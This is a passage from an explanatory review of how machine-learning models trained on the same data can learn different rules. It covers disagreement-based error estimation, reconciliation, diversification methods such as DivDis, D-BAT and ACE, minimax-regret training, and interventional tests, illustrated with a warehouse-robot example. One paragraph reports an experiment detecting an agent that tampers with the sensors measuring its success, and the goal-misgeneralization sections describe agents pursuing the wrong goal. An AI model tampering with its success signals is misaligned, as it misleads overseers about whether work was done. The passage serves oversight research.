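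Models also share errors when they estimate numbers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) compared 15 models on rough estimates. Between pairs of models, average errors on each question had a mean correlation of 0.827, or 0.60 to 0.69 by methods less sensitive to extreme values. Mistakes in the answer key would also produce correlated errors, but removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the average errors only slightly. The models may have learned from similar text, or the questions may be misleading in a consistent direction.

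In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.771. If K forecasters have errors of the same typical size and a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

For these three models the result is about 0.85, roughly what 1.2 independent forecasters would achieve. Even faultless forecasters would have somewhat correlated errors, because their errors all depend on the same unpredictable outcome. But this applies to people too, and the typical correlation between human forecasters in earlier research was only 0.1 to 0.3.

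An overseer who knows the right answers to some questions can measure shared error directly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses this ratio:

shared-error rate = (cases where both models give the same wrong answer) ÷ (cases where at least one is wrong)

Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 800, exactly one is right on 50, both are wrong with different answers on 30, and both give the same wrong answer on 120. The shared-error rate is 120 out of the 200 questions that at least one model got wrong, or 60%. The models disagree on only 8% of questions, although their average error rate is 17.5%. The CoinRun agents were a more extreme case, since nearly all ran past the coin and they barely disagreed.

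### When the disagreement rate equals the error rate

Two networks that each have an error rate of e can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 2e of the inputs. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that in practice the disagreement rate is often close to e. They trained image classifiers on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, changing only the starting weights. On new photographs, the average error was 33.7%, and two networks disagreed on an average of 30.7%. A developer could therefore have estimated the error fairly well from unlabelled photographs.

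They proved that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble of all possible training runs is calibrated. The ensemble is calibrated if, among all the inputs to which a share q of the runs give a particular answer, that answer is right for a share q of them. This must hold for every answer and every value of q.

For example, suppose that for each of 100 photographs, 80% of the runs answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog". Two runs chosen at random disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80 of the photographs show cats and 20 show dogs. A random run is wrong about 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. Without calibration, the same disagreement can go with very different error rates:

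| What the 100 photographs show | Disagreement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cats and 20 dogs | 32% | 32% |
| 100 cats | 32% | 20% |
| 100 dogs | 32% | 80% |

The equality holds for averages and doesn't identify which inputs the models get wrong. The networks' disagreement rate was higher than their error rate on many inputs and lower on many others, and these differences roughly cancelled out.

Checking calibration on a new kind of input requires the correct answers, and a developer who has those can measure the error directly. Kirsch and Gal (2022) make this objection in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge it. Kirsch and Gal also tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration was worse on inputs where the networks disagreed more, and worse still on a related dataset that included photographs from another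 source.

Jiang and colleagues' own tests on unfamiliar inputs gave mixed results. They trained networks on one of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on a large photo collection, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate in most combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

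The method fails differently in the second warehouse. The earlier group of 100 robots splits evenly on the pillars and includes one robot that looks for vests. Two robots picked at random from this group disagree on about 20% of all encounters, but their true error rate is about 0.001%, because only the one bad robot errs, and only in front of ten people. The method would therefore report thousands of mistakes at pillars where no robot has made one. If all 100 robots looked for vests, the estimate would stay the same even though every robot would drive at all ten people.

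### Predicting accuracy on a new collection

A second method tries to predict how accuracy changes when the inputs change. On many new datasets, models' accuracy there plotted against their accuracy on familiar data falls close to a straight line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, discovered that for neural networks the agreement between pairs of models usually falls on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so a developer can fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy:

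Φ⁻¹(rate on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(rate on familiar data) + b

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, which makes the points fit a straight line better. For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, the line fitted to agreement had slope a = 0.870 and intercept b = −0.239. For a network with 90% accuracy on clear photographs, this line predicts 81% accuracy in fog, while the line fitted to the true accuracies predicts 80%.

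Baek and colleagues studied eight changes of dataset, using at least 150 models for most of them. The line held for six, with predictions within about two percentage points on average. It failed for images of cancer tissue and pictures from wildlife cameras, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. A developer could therefore have seen from the unlabelled data that the method was unreliable in those two cases, but would get no such warning with the calibration condition. However, nobody has fully explained the observed match between the two lines, and it didn't hold for other kinds of model, such as decision forests.

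The method also depends on how the developer makes the models differ. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this with models that shared one set of pretrained weights and received only light further training. Giving each model's new final layer different random starting weights reliably produced the line, but changing the order of the examples or training on different subsets of the data did not. Models pretrained on different data could also produce it.

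Even where the method works, an error of two percentage points in the second warehouse would be 200 encounters, enough to hide the ten people without vests.

### Letting the data settle a dispute

When two models disagree often enough on familiar inputs, data can show that at least one of them needs correcting. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) proved this in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* for models that predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend.

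Suppose two models' predictions differ by more than ε for a share α of the population. These people fall into two groups, those to whom the first model gives the higher probability and those to whom the second does. The larger group contains at least a share α/2 of the population, and the models' average predictions for it differ by more than ε. The group's true average can't be within ε/2 of both predictions, so at least one model is wrong by ε/2 or more. Since the group is large, a moderate amount of data is enough to find out which one.

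In an invented example, two models assess 10,000 prisoners. For 1,000 of them, the first model predicts a 60% chance of reoffending and the second predicts 40%. If 550 of them reoffend, the first model's prediction is 5 points too high and the second's is 15 points too low. Adding 15 points to the second model's predictions for this group lowers its Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, by 0.1 × 0.15² = 0.00225. The developer then looks for another large group on which the corrected models disagree. Every correction reduces the error, so the process must eventually stop, which happens only when the models differ by more than ε for a share of the population smaller than α.

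This is compatible with the conflicts found in large Rashomon sets. Roth and colleagues explain that those sets contain only models of a chosen class, and reconciliation can produce a model outside that class. For example, a small decision tree with corrections for several groups of people is no longer a small decision tree. Persistent disagreement on familiar cases can therefore mean that the developer's choice of model class has ruled out a better model.

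In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure on five datasets, and pairs of models quickly came to make almost identical predictions. They also showed that one model that predicts accurately for a minority group can improve the others' predictions for that group, if the group is large enough.

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) extended the idea from pairs of models to Rashomon sets in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*. They approximated each set with 25 good models of several types and repeatedly corrected the pairs that disagreed most. They counted two models as disagreeing on a case if their probabilities differed by more than five percentage points. Across four datasets, the method cut the average disagreement rate by 90.5% to 99.8%. Its accuracy ranged from 0.7% lower to 2.6% higher than that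 of averaging the models.

Some of this convergence is built into the method. Each correction moves the worse model partly towards the recorded outcomes and partly towards the set's original average prediction. Haghighat and colleagues accept a correction only if it reduces the error on the disputed cases, so the models can't converge by becoming less accurate on those cases. But the gap between the final predictions and the outcomes of similar cases shrank by only 1.3% to 5.1%. Haghighat and colleagues point out that bringing models together doesn't remove a bias that all of them share.

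One of their optional steps could even strengthen a shared bias. Before reconciling the models, it reverses any training label that the models' average prediction confidently contradicts. This is reasonable if the labels are mistakes. But suppose the warehouse's records included a few people without vests, correctly labelled "stop", and all the robots had learned to look for vests. The step would change those correct labels to "drive on".

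Reconciliation also can't guarantee that the final models are right. Roth and colleagues give the example of a record in which it rains on half of all days. Every day may have had a 50% chance of rain, or God may have chosen the rainy days at random before time began, so that each day's chance was either 0% or 100%. The record would look the same either way, and two forecasters who both say 50% would have no disagreement to reconcile.

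The guarantee also applies only to the distribution the data came from. Models A and B never disagree in the first warehouse, so reconciliation has nothing to correct there. In the second warehouse they disagree on 0.1% of encounters, so a procedure that stops when disagreement falls below 1% would leave B unchanged. For the few people on whom models still differ, Roth and colleagues suggest consulting a panel of experts or using the prediction most favourable to the person. Ten encounters are few enough for the company to handle this way, if it can identify them.

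### Disagreement that comes from the starting weights

Engineers often use the spread of an ensemble's predictions to measure how much the models have yet to learn. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proved that the spread can instead reflect how the engineers set up training.

The simplest case is a model with two weights:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the only training example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the right answer is 3. Training moves w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ at its random starting value, because w₂ has no effect on the error. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, each model therefore predicts its starting value of w₂. The models almost agree if the engineers drew the starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, and disagree widely if they used 10, even though the training example gives no information about w₂ in either case.

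For any linear model with more weights than examples, trained on data without noise, Young's theorem gives the spread as

variance of the predictions = α² × ‖P_N x‖²

Here α is the standard deviation of the starting weights, and ‖P_N x‖² is the squared length of the part of the input x that lies in directions the training examples don't cover. In the simplest case, this squared length is 0 for the training example and 1 for the new input. In experiments with 60 weights and 20 examples, the spread of ensembles of 256 models differed from the formula by a median of 1.9%.

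The theorem casts more doubt on the size of the ensemble's spread than on its use for ranking inputs. If the true weights come from a bell curve with standard deviation τ, the correct uncertainty is τ² × ‖P_N x‖². The ensemble's figure is then wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², which could be enormous but is the same for every input, so the ensemble would still correctly identify the inputs that the data constrain least. This holds for linear models whose true weights follow such a bell curve, but may not hold for deep networks.

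Young also describes the opposite failure, in which disagreement disappears but the uncertainty remains. In a simple example, networks are trained on a long series of small tasks, each with its own hidden coin toss. They must predict how the coin landed from examples that reveal nothing about it. The best prediction is 50%, so they all learn to give it, whatever their seeds. In a slightly noisier version of this experiment, the disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, while the uncertainty it was supposed to measure stayed at 0.368. An overseer could still see from the predictions of 50% that the networks were unsure. But their agreement would make the uncertainty look like pure chance, even though a single look at the coin would remove it.

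### Disagreement far from the training data

A world model is a network that predicts how a robot's surroundings will change after an action, so the robot can try out plans before acting. Developers often treat disagreement among world models as a warning that a prediction may be wrong. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested this warning with five versions of one model for a simulated running robot, each trained from different starting weights.

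The test compared two rankings of the same situations, one by how much the models disagreed and the other by how wrong their predictions were. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.678 when the robot took actions typical of its normal task, but only 0.027, too small to distinguish from zero, when it took random actions. In a follow-up experiment, the disagreement ranking became less reliable as either the starting situation or the actions became less familiar.

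This may be partly because the models' predicted futures were closer together than the real ones and drifted towards situations in the training data. Models that all drift this way would agree with one another while being wrong, although Vakalis did not establish that this was the cause. The five models also used the same fixed network to process images, which could be another source of shared error.

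This near-total failure occurred in one family of models. In two other families, tested across a range of situations and actions, the correlations were 0.776 and 0.417. Vakalis also combined disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data, which improved the ranking slightly in the first family but made it slightly worse in the other two. An overseer therefore needs to retest a correction that works for one kind of model before using it on another.

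### What an overseer can infer

When models disagree, the overseer first has to find out whether the question has one right answer. If it does, at least one model is wrong, and the case deserves a closer look. The vote may help identify which model to suspect, but a lone dissenter can be right, as when one robot stops for a person and 99 drive on. If several answers are acceptable, even a large disagreement is not evidence of error.

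Agreement is harder to interpret than disagreement. Suppose each of three robots has a 10% chance of failing to recognise a person in a wheelchair. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If the failures come from a shortcut that all three share, it is 10%, the same as for one robot. On inputs like the training data, the overseer can use known answers to measure how often the robots fail together and decide how much to trust their agreement. That measurement may not hold for unfamiliar inputs, so three robots that agree there may deserve no more trust than one.

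## Training models to expose what the data leave open

If three robots share a shortcut, training more with new seeds may only make their vote look more convincing. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) suggests why seeds can matter so little, by proving that the usual training algorithm favours a shortcut in one simple setting. A single model's uncertainty is no better as a warning. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) uses a toy problem to illustrate that a model's uncertainty estimates depend on the same shortcut as its answers, so it can be confidently wrong where the shortcut fails.

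Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, found that an ordinary ensemble can be of little help. They trained models to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which every waterbird was in front of water and every landbird in front of land. The test photographs mixed birds and backgrounds, and each method was scored by its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations it handled worst. An ensemble of two ordinary models scored 34.8%. When the researchers instead trained two models to differ and used a few labels to choose between them, they scored 82.4%.

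### Fit the old data, differ on the new

Most methods of this kind follow the same steps:

1. The developer collects labelled examples and some unlabelled inputs from the new setting.
2. Two or more models learn to answer the labelled examples correctly.
3. The same training rewards the models for answering the unlabelled inputs differently.
4. A person labels a few of the inputs on which the models differ most, and the developer keeps the model that gets most of them right.

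Steps 2 and 3 combine into one quantity for training to minimise:

total loss = error on the labelled examples + α × agreement on the unlabelled inputs

The number α sets how strongly the developer rewards differences between the models. Lee and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. One model can classify by the animal and another by the background, and a single labelled picture of a cow in the desert shows which model is right.

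In the warehouse, the unlabelled inputs could be camera recordings from the second building. If one model learned to stop for vests and another for people, a single label on a person without a vest would be enough to choose between them. Lee and colleagues found that step 4 can need as little as one label, which was enough to find the better model on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a car or truck. On harder tasks, their method with four labels from the new setting did better than two ways of retraining an ordinary model with 128 labels.

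The new inputs have to include cases where the rules give different answers. A related limit applies to methods that learn from several labelled environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that even unlimited data may not identify the intended features if the misleading correlation doesn't vary across those environments. The company would therefore need recordings from a building where some people wear no vest.

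### Different features or different answers

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, look for models that use different features. They start with a definition of how underspecified a task is:

degree of underspecification = volume(H′) ÷ volume(H)

H is the set of all models that the chosen design allows. H′ is the largest subset of H in which every model has low error on training and held-out data, and any two models give different answers on almost every off-distribution input. Taken literally, the requirement to disagree is too strong for yes-or-no questions. If two models give opposite answers to an input, a third has to agree with one of them, so H′ could never contain more than two distinct models. In practice, Teney and colleagues use the number of distinct models they can train as a sign of how underspecified the task is.

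Training makes the models distinct by penalizing similar input gradients. A model's input gradient at a picture measures how much its output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The penalty for two models is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients, which is 1 if both respond to the same changes and 0 if the gradients are at right angles.

This penalty alone produces many useless differences between models. A picture has thousands of pixels, so two models can satisfy the penalty by depending on different isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty for sensitivity to changes that don't occur in natural pictures. They learn what natural changes look like from unlabelled pictures, ideally including the kinds the model will be used on. The second penalty removes many differences that fail one of the four conditions for harmful underspecification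 because they would show up only on inputs that can't occur.

They tested the method on collages of four small pictures, any of which was enough to predict the label in training. An ordinary model learned only the easiest picture, a handwritten 0 or 1. It was right about 99.8% of the time when the label followed the digit and about 50% of the time when the label followed any other picture. They scored each set of models by taking the best model's accuracy for each of the four pictures and averaging the results. An earlier method without the penalty for unnatural changes needed 128 models to reach 79.2%. With the penalty, eight models reached 76.2%. Further training and combining the best models raised this to 85.4%, close to the 85.5% reached by models trained directly on each test.

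Those figures assume that somebody picks the best model for each test. On tissue images from different hospitals, using 12 models and the later steps raised the best accuracy on a new hospital from 68.4% to 82.5%, but the best model for one new hospital was usually not the best for another. Accuracy on the familiar hospitals didn't show which model would be best for either. Fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the new hospital were enough to rank the models almost perfectly.

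The method of Lee and colleagues, called DivDis, compares answers instead of gradients. For each pair of models, it minimises the mutual information between their answers on the unlabelled inputs:

mutual information = KL( joint probabilities of both answers, product of the separate probabilities )

KL is the same measure of distance used in Rashomon capacity. The result is zero when one model's answer gives no information about the other's. Another term stops a model from giving the same answer to every new input.

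Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, reward as much disagreement as possible. Their method, D-BAT, trains one model in the ordinary way, then trains another against it with this penalty on each unlabelled input:

agreement penalty = −log( p₁(0) × p₂(1) + p₁(1) × p₂(0) )

Here p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to answer 0, and so on. The penalty is zero only if the two models are certain of opposite answers. On handwritten digits whose colour and shape both predicted the label in training, an ordinary model was right 12.3% of the time once the colours were random, while the better D-BAT model was right 90.2% of the time. On some tasks, accuracy depended heavily on which unlabelled inputs were used. In pictures that joined a digit to a car or truck, D-BAT reached 73.3% accuracy with unlabelled pictures of the same kind as the test, but 58.0% when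 the unlabelled pictures showed frogs, cats and other objects.

Lee and colleagues did not reward complete disagreement because two models can disagree on every new input while using the same feature, if one reverses the other's answers. Requiring statistical independence excludes such pairs, but it also requires a particular amount of disagreement, which may also be the wrong amount.

### How often the rules should differ

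*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) defines the mix rate as the share of new inputs on which the candidate concepts differ. If "waterbird" and "water in the background" differ on 100 of 1,000 unlabelled pictures, the mix rate is 10%.

D-BAT would penalise the two correct classifiers for agreeing on the other 900 pictures. If each answer is equally common, DivDis would favour a contrived pair that differed on 400 more, because two classifiers' answers can be independent only when they differ on 500. That pair could have zero mutual information, while the correct pair would have about 0.53 bits. Both methods would therefore push the models away from the rules the developer hopes to find.

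ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, asks the developer for a lower bound on the mix rate instead. With two models and two possible answers, its loss on the unlabelled inputs is

L = (1/k) × the sum over x in T₀₁ of [ −log p₁(0|x) − log p₂(1|x) ] + (1/k) × the sum over x in T₁₀ of [ −log p₁(1|x) − log p₂(0|x) ]

T₀₁ contains the k inputs with the highest p₁(0|x) × p₂(1|x), on which the current models are most likely to answer 0 and 1 respectively. T₁₀ contains the k inputs with the highest p₁(1|x) × p₂(0|x). For 1,000 inputs and a lower bound of 10%, k is 50. The algorithm selects both sets again at each training step. It then minimises the usual error on labelled examples plus a term, multiplied by a chosen weight, that falls as the models disagree more confidently on the selected inputs.

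ACE does not penalise agreement on any other input. The two bird classifiers have a loss of zero whether they differ on 50 pictures in each direction or on 500. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair reaches the lowest possible loss whenever the bound is no higher than the true rate in each direction.

| Method | What it rewards on new inputs | Mix rate at which the correct pair has the lowest loss |
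|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Statistically independent answers | 50%, if both answers are equally common |
| D-BAT | Opposite answers everywhere | 100% |
| ACE | Confident disagreement on selected inputs | Any rate at or above the chosen bound |

They compared the methods on six datasets of points, images and text, at mix rates from 10% to 100%. They scored each method by how much better its models learned both the intended rule and the shortcut than models trained the ordinary way. DivDis peaked at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%. ACE with a bound of 10% beat every other method at a mix rate of 10%. With a bound of 50%, ACE was the best method at mix rates of 50% and above but did poorly at lower rates.

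ACE with the 10% bound also got worse as the true rate rose, although the proof covers those rates. Training may not find the correct pair even if it has the lowest possible loss, because other pairs can have the same loss. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training also gives two correct classifiers the lowest possible loss. A bound far below the true rate leaves the models' answers undetermined on most of the inputs where the rules disagree.

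Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, had already found the same weakness in DivDis and D-BAT. Each did best at the mix rate its loss assumes, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other rates. Which network worked better also depended on the unlabelled photographs. With one set, D-BAT reached 89.2% accuracy using a simple network and 56.7% using ResNet18, an image network. With another set and the same labelled photographs, the simple network reached 55.4% and ResNet18 77.0%.

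Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from using more than two models, and they proved that variety alone guarantees little. For example, from the 256 ways to answer eight yes-or-no questions, one can choose 15 so that any two differ on at least half the questions but none is right on more than half. A few varied models are useful only if the training algorithm already tends towards rules like the intended one.

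For ACE, the developer must also choose the bound. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several and taking the highest one before the loss on held-out inputs rises sharply, since a bound above the true rate forces the correct pair to make mistakes. This gave a strong signal on artificial datasets and a moderate one on realistic ones, but they used the right answers to decide how large a rise counted as sharp.

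The second warehouse would be much harder than any of these tests. If the only question is whether to stop, "person" and "yellow vest" differ on 10 of the 10,000 encounters, a mix rate of 0.1%. A bound of 10% would force the models to disagree on 1,000 encounters, including at least 990 where the two rules agree. Even with the right bound, ACE might rarely get a useful case. In the image and text experiments, it picked inputs from batches of 64, and about 94% of such batches from the warehouse would include no person without a vest.

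### Natural and artificial disagreement

Suppose a model makes the robot stop for vests in the first building, where the floor is green, and do the opposite wherever the floor is grey. The model fits the labelled data perfectly and disagrees with model B on every encounter in a building with a grey floor. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method, D-BAT, can introduce a new shortcut like this if telling the new inputs from the old ones is easier than learning a different feature.

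Daniels and colleagues call disagreement artificial when it appears on inputs where the candidate concepts agree, and natural when it comes from a real difference between concepts, such as "person" and "yellow vest". Rewarding disagreement on only a few inputs reduces the incentive for artificial disagreement, which partly addresses the problem of irrelevant differences.

The answer depends on an assumption about human concepts. ACE rewards confident answers, which tends to move the boundary between a model's answers away from the selected inputs and into regions where inputs are rare. Daniels and colleagues assume that the boundaries of human concepts lie there too. They appeal to the natural abstractions hypothesis, roughly the idea that the world's structure leads people and machines to similar concepts.

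This is plausible for people and vests, since few things are halfway between a person and an empty aisle. It is less plausible for hateful jokes, because many posts are borderline and moderators disagree about where to draw the line. The intended boundary may run through a region with many examples, and a method that avoids such regions could find a neater rule that nobody intended. Daniels and colleagues also accept that models may learn to disagree because of unrelated features.

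The researchers also tried ACE on a problem closer to oversight, detecting when an agent has tampered with the sensors that measure its success. In the trusted examples, the sensors reported success only when the task had succeeded. In the untrusted examples, about 10% of the reported successes were fake. ACE distinguished real from fake successes better than DivDis and two simple baselines did. The best method on both datasets learned from cases in which the sensors contradicted one another. ACE didn't use this clue, and a more careful agent might not leave it. But ACE did benefit from the researchers' knowledge that the agent never tampered after a real success, which led them to set it up to look for disagreement in only one direction.

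### Training agents where they lose the most

In reinforcement learning, a few unusual situations may show that an agent has learned the wrong goal, but ordinary training can give them too little weight. In an invented example, a mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, which is in the top left corner of 999 out of 1,000 mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner averages 0.999 points, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average could produce it.

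Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, instead train the agent on the situations in which it has the greatest regret:

regret = the best reward possible in this situation − the reward the agent earns there

The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 in the 999 ordinary mazes and 1 in the unusual one. An algorithm that selects mazes with high regret will therefore keep choosing the unusual maze until the mouse learns to find the cheese.

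The researchers proved that ordinary training can produce an agent with the wrong goal if the situations that would reveal it are rare enough, and that minimising the maximum regret cannot produce such an agent. In the simple case where the agent can see which maze it is in, some agent would do as well as possible in every maze, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. Any agent within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every maze, and in any mixture of mazes it meets later. The guarantee requires that training can reach every relevant maze and that the search for high regret succeeds.

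They tested this in three small grid worlds, varying the share of revealing mazes from 0.001% to 10%. In the first world, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in the second, it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and keys were scarce in most training mazes, so collecting them was nearly always worthwhile. Agents trained the ordinary way pursued the wrong goal until revealing mazes made up about 10% of the total in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task.

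With the cheese usually in the corner, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of the mazes were revealing, and some did so with fewer. The most flexible method, ACCEL, also makes small edits to mazes with high regret. It was robust at every share of revealing mazes above zero when the researchers calculated the best possible reward exactly. When ACCEL had to estimate that reward from the agent's best past result, it did worse than ordinary training on the key task, because the agent rarely did well there by chance and the regret estimates were therefore unreliable. If edits could create revealing mazes, ACCEL could learn the right goal even when the original mazes included none.

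Regret would also distinguish harmful disagreement about people from harmless disagreement about pillars. A robot that drives at a person without a vest has high regret, but passing a pillar on either side earns the same reward, so the choice of side adds no regret. None of the methods that reward disagreement can make this distinction. Regret can make it only because the reward already depends on whether the robot drives at people but not on which side of a pillar it passes.

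Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their method assumes the reward is correct in the revealing situations. This is easy to ensure in CoinRun, because the game can always detect whether the agent has reached the coin. The warehouse company would need a simulator that includes people without vests and penalises the robot for failing to stop for them. If the simulator recognised people by their vests, driving on towards someone without one would produce no regret, and the search would miss the most dangerous encounters.

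### One human choice in CoinRun

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used an earlier version of ACE on the agent that runs past the coin, without giving it any reward on the new levels. After standard training, the agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places. ACE used the recorded images to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand side. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each, so the choice supplied a single bit of information. The agent then trained further on the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

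| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right, with jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, aiming for both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The random agent is an important baseline here because an agent that keeps moving right often touches the coin by accident. Standard training beat the random agent by only 3.63 percentage points, while ACE with the human choice beat it by 16.20. In one level, the ACE agent also turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

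Outsiders can't easily check this result. Armstrong and colleagues, several of whom worked for the company Aligned AI, call the algorithm proprietary and don't explain how it produced the two reward functions. A reader of the post *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation* asked for technical details of the company's method and was told about a forthcoming paper. Daniels and colleagues have since published the loss for classifiers, noting that a patent is pending, but their experiments don't include CoinRun.

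The human choice was easy because ACE offered only two goals, and the difference between them mattered. In the second warehouse, models can also differ in a more common way, the side on which they pass pillars. Suppose the company extends ACE to everything the robot does and sets the bound at 0.1%, the right rate for people without vests. ACE then needs its two models to disagree on ten encounters. If they already pass pillars on different sides, ten of the 4,000 pillars meet that requirement, and both models can keep looking for vests.

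The overseer would then see two pictures of a robot passing a pillar and have to say which was correct. The disagreement is natural, since left and right are different, but it is as irrelevant as the wind patterns and elevations that worried Soares. The company could avoid it by limiting the search to decisions about stopping, but only if someone already knows those are the ones that matter.

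## Tests that decide between rival models

ACE relies on training to find a disagreement. An overseer can instead search for an input on which rival models differ, determine the right answer, and discard the models that get it wrong. This takes deliberate effort, so it makes the most sense for disagreements that ordinary data will never settle.

### Inputs not yet seen and inputs never produced

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 in the first warehouse involves a person in a wheelchair. A log of 1,000 encounters has about a 37% chance of including none, but a log of 10,000 will almost certainly include some. With enough data, then, two robots that differ only in how they respond to people in wheelchairs will get different scores. More data from that warehouse won't help if the robots differ only in how they respond to people without vests, because nobody enters the building without one.

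In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) compared these two situations using pictures of handwritten digits. Each picture shows a pointer digit, a left digit and a right digit, in ink that ranges from green to red. Digits from 5 to 9 count as large, and the rest count as small. A small pointer selects the left digit, a large pointer selects the right one, and the task is to say whether the selected digit is large. In one kind of training set, large digits were always reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could do the task by shape or by hue. In a second kind, one digit in 100 had a random hue, and in a third, one in ten did.

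The researchers trained ordinary image networks on these sets. They then edited one digit at a time, either recolouring it or swapping it for a digit of the other size, and counted the answers that were wrong by the shape rule:

| Training pictures | Hue always follows size | One digit in 100 has a random hue | One digit in ten has a random hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 28% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 24% | 9% |
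| 60,000 | 26% | 13% | 3% |

When hue always followed size in the training set, networks trained on 60,000 pictures made no errors on held-out pictures but misclassified 26% of the edited pictures. A rule that used only hue would have the same error rate, so the networks had evidently learned to use hue. More data helped only when the training set contained at least a few digits whose hue did not match their size.

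### The observational floor

Khanzadeh and colleagues proved that no way of learning from the log alone can avoid this problem. Their theorem concerns interventions, which are deliberate changes to some features of a case. An intervention is admissible if the tester is able and allowed to make it. For two models P and P′, let R(P, P′) be the share of admissible interventions on which they give different answers. Then

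max over P* in V of E[ R(L(S), P*) ] ≥ ½ × max over P and P′ in V of R(P, P′)

Here S is the data, V is the set of models that fit S, and L(S) is the model a learner picks after seeing S. P* is the true system, which could be any member of V, and E averages over the learner's random choices. The right-hand side is the observational floor. If an admissible intervention separates two models that differ only on cases the training distribution never produces, the floor stays above zero however much data the learner sees.

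The warehouse gives a two-model example. The log shows people in vests and a robot that stops for them, and the learner has to work out the robot's rule. Suppose three interventions are admissible:

| Change | A robot that stops for people | A robot that stops for vests |
|---|---|---|
| The person takes off the vest | Stops | Drives on |
| The person leaves but hangs the vest in the aisle | Drives on | Stops |
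| The person leaves in the vest | Drives on | Drives on |

The two rules differ on two of the three changes, so R is 2/3 and the floor is 1/3. The log is the same whichever rule is true, so the learner's report is the same too. On each of the first two changes, the report can match only one of the rules. So its error if "people" is true and its error if "vests" is true add up to at least 2/3, and at least one is 1/3 or more. A learner that picks a rule by coin toss has an expected error of exactly 1/3 in both cases.

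The floor is a limit on the worst case, so a learner whose inductive bias happens to favour the intended rule may still get every case right, though no one can confirm this from the log. The digit networks did not have such a bias. In a simpler version with pure red and green ink, the shape and colour rules differ on half of all single changes, which gives a floor of 25%. Networks trained on 60,000 of those pictures were wrong by the shape rule on 50% of the changes.

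### Removing rivals one test at a time

Khanzadeh and colleagues' method, Interventional Separation Selection, replaces passive data with chosen tests:

1. The tester starts with every candidate model that fits the existing data.
2. The tester finds the cheapest admissible intervention on which two surviving candidates differ.
3. The tester carries it out on the true system and records the answer.
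4. The tester discards every candidate that predicted a different answer.
5. The tester repeats steps 2 to 4 until no admissible intervention within a chosen cost limit, R, separates any two survivors.

The cost of an intervention measures how far it departs from the observed case. In the simplest version, each changed feature has a fixed price and the cost is the sum of the prices. The separation cost of two models is then

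k(P, P′) = the lowest cost of any admissible intervention on which P and P′ answer differently

If no such intervention exists, the separation cost is infinite. The procedure stops when every pair of survivors has a separation cost above R.

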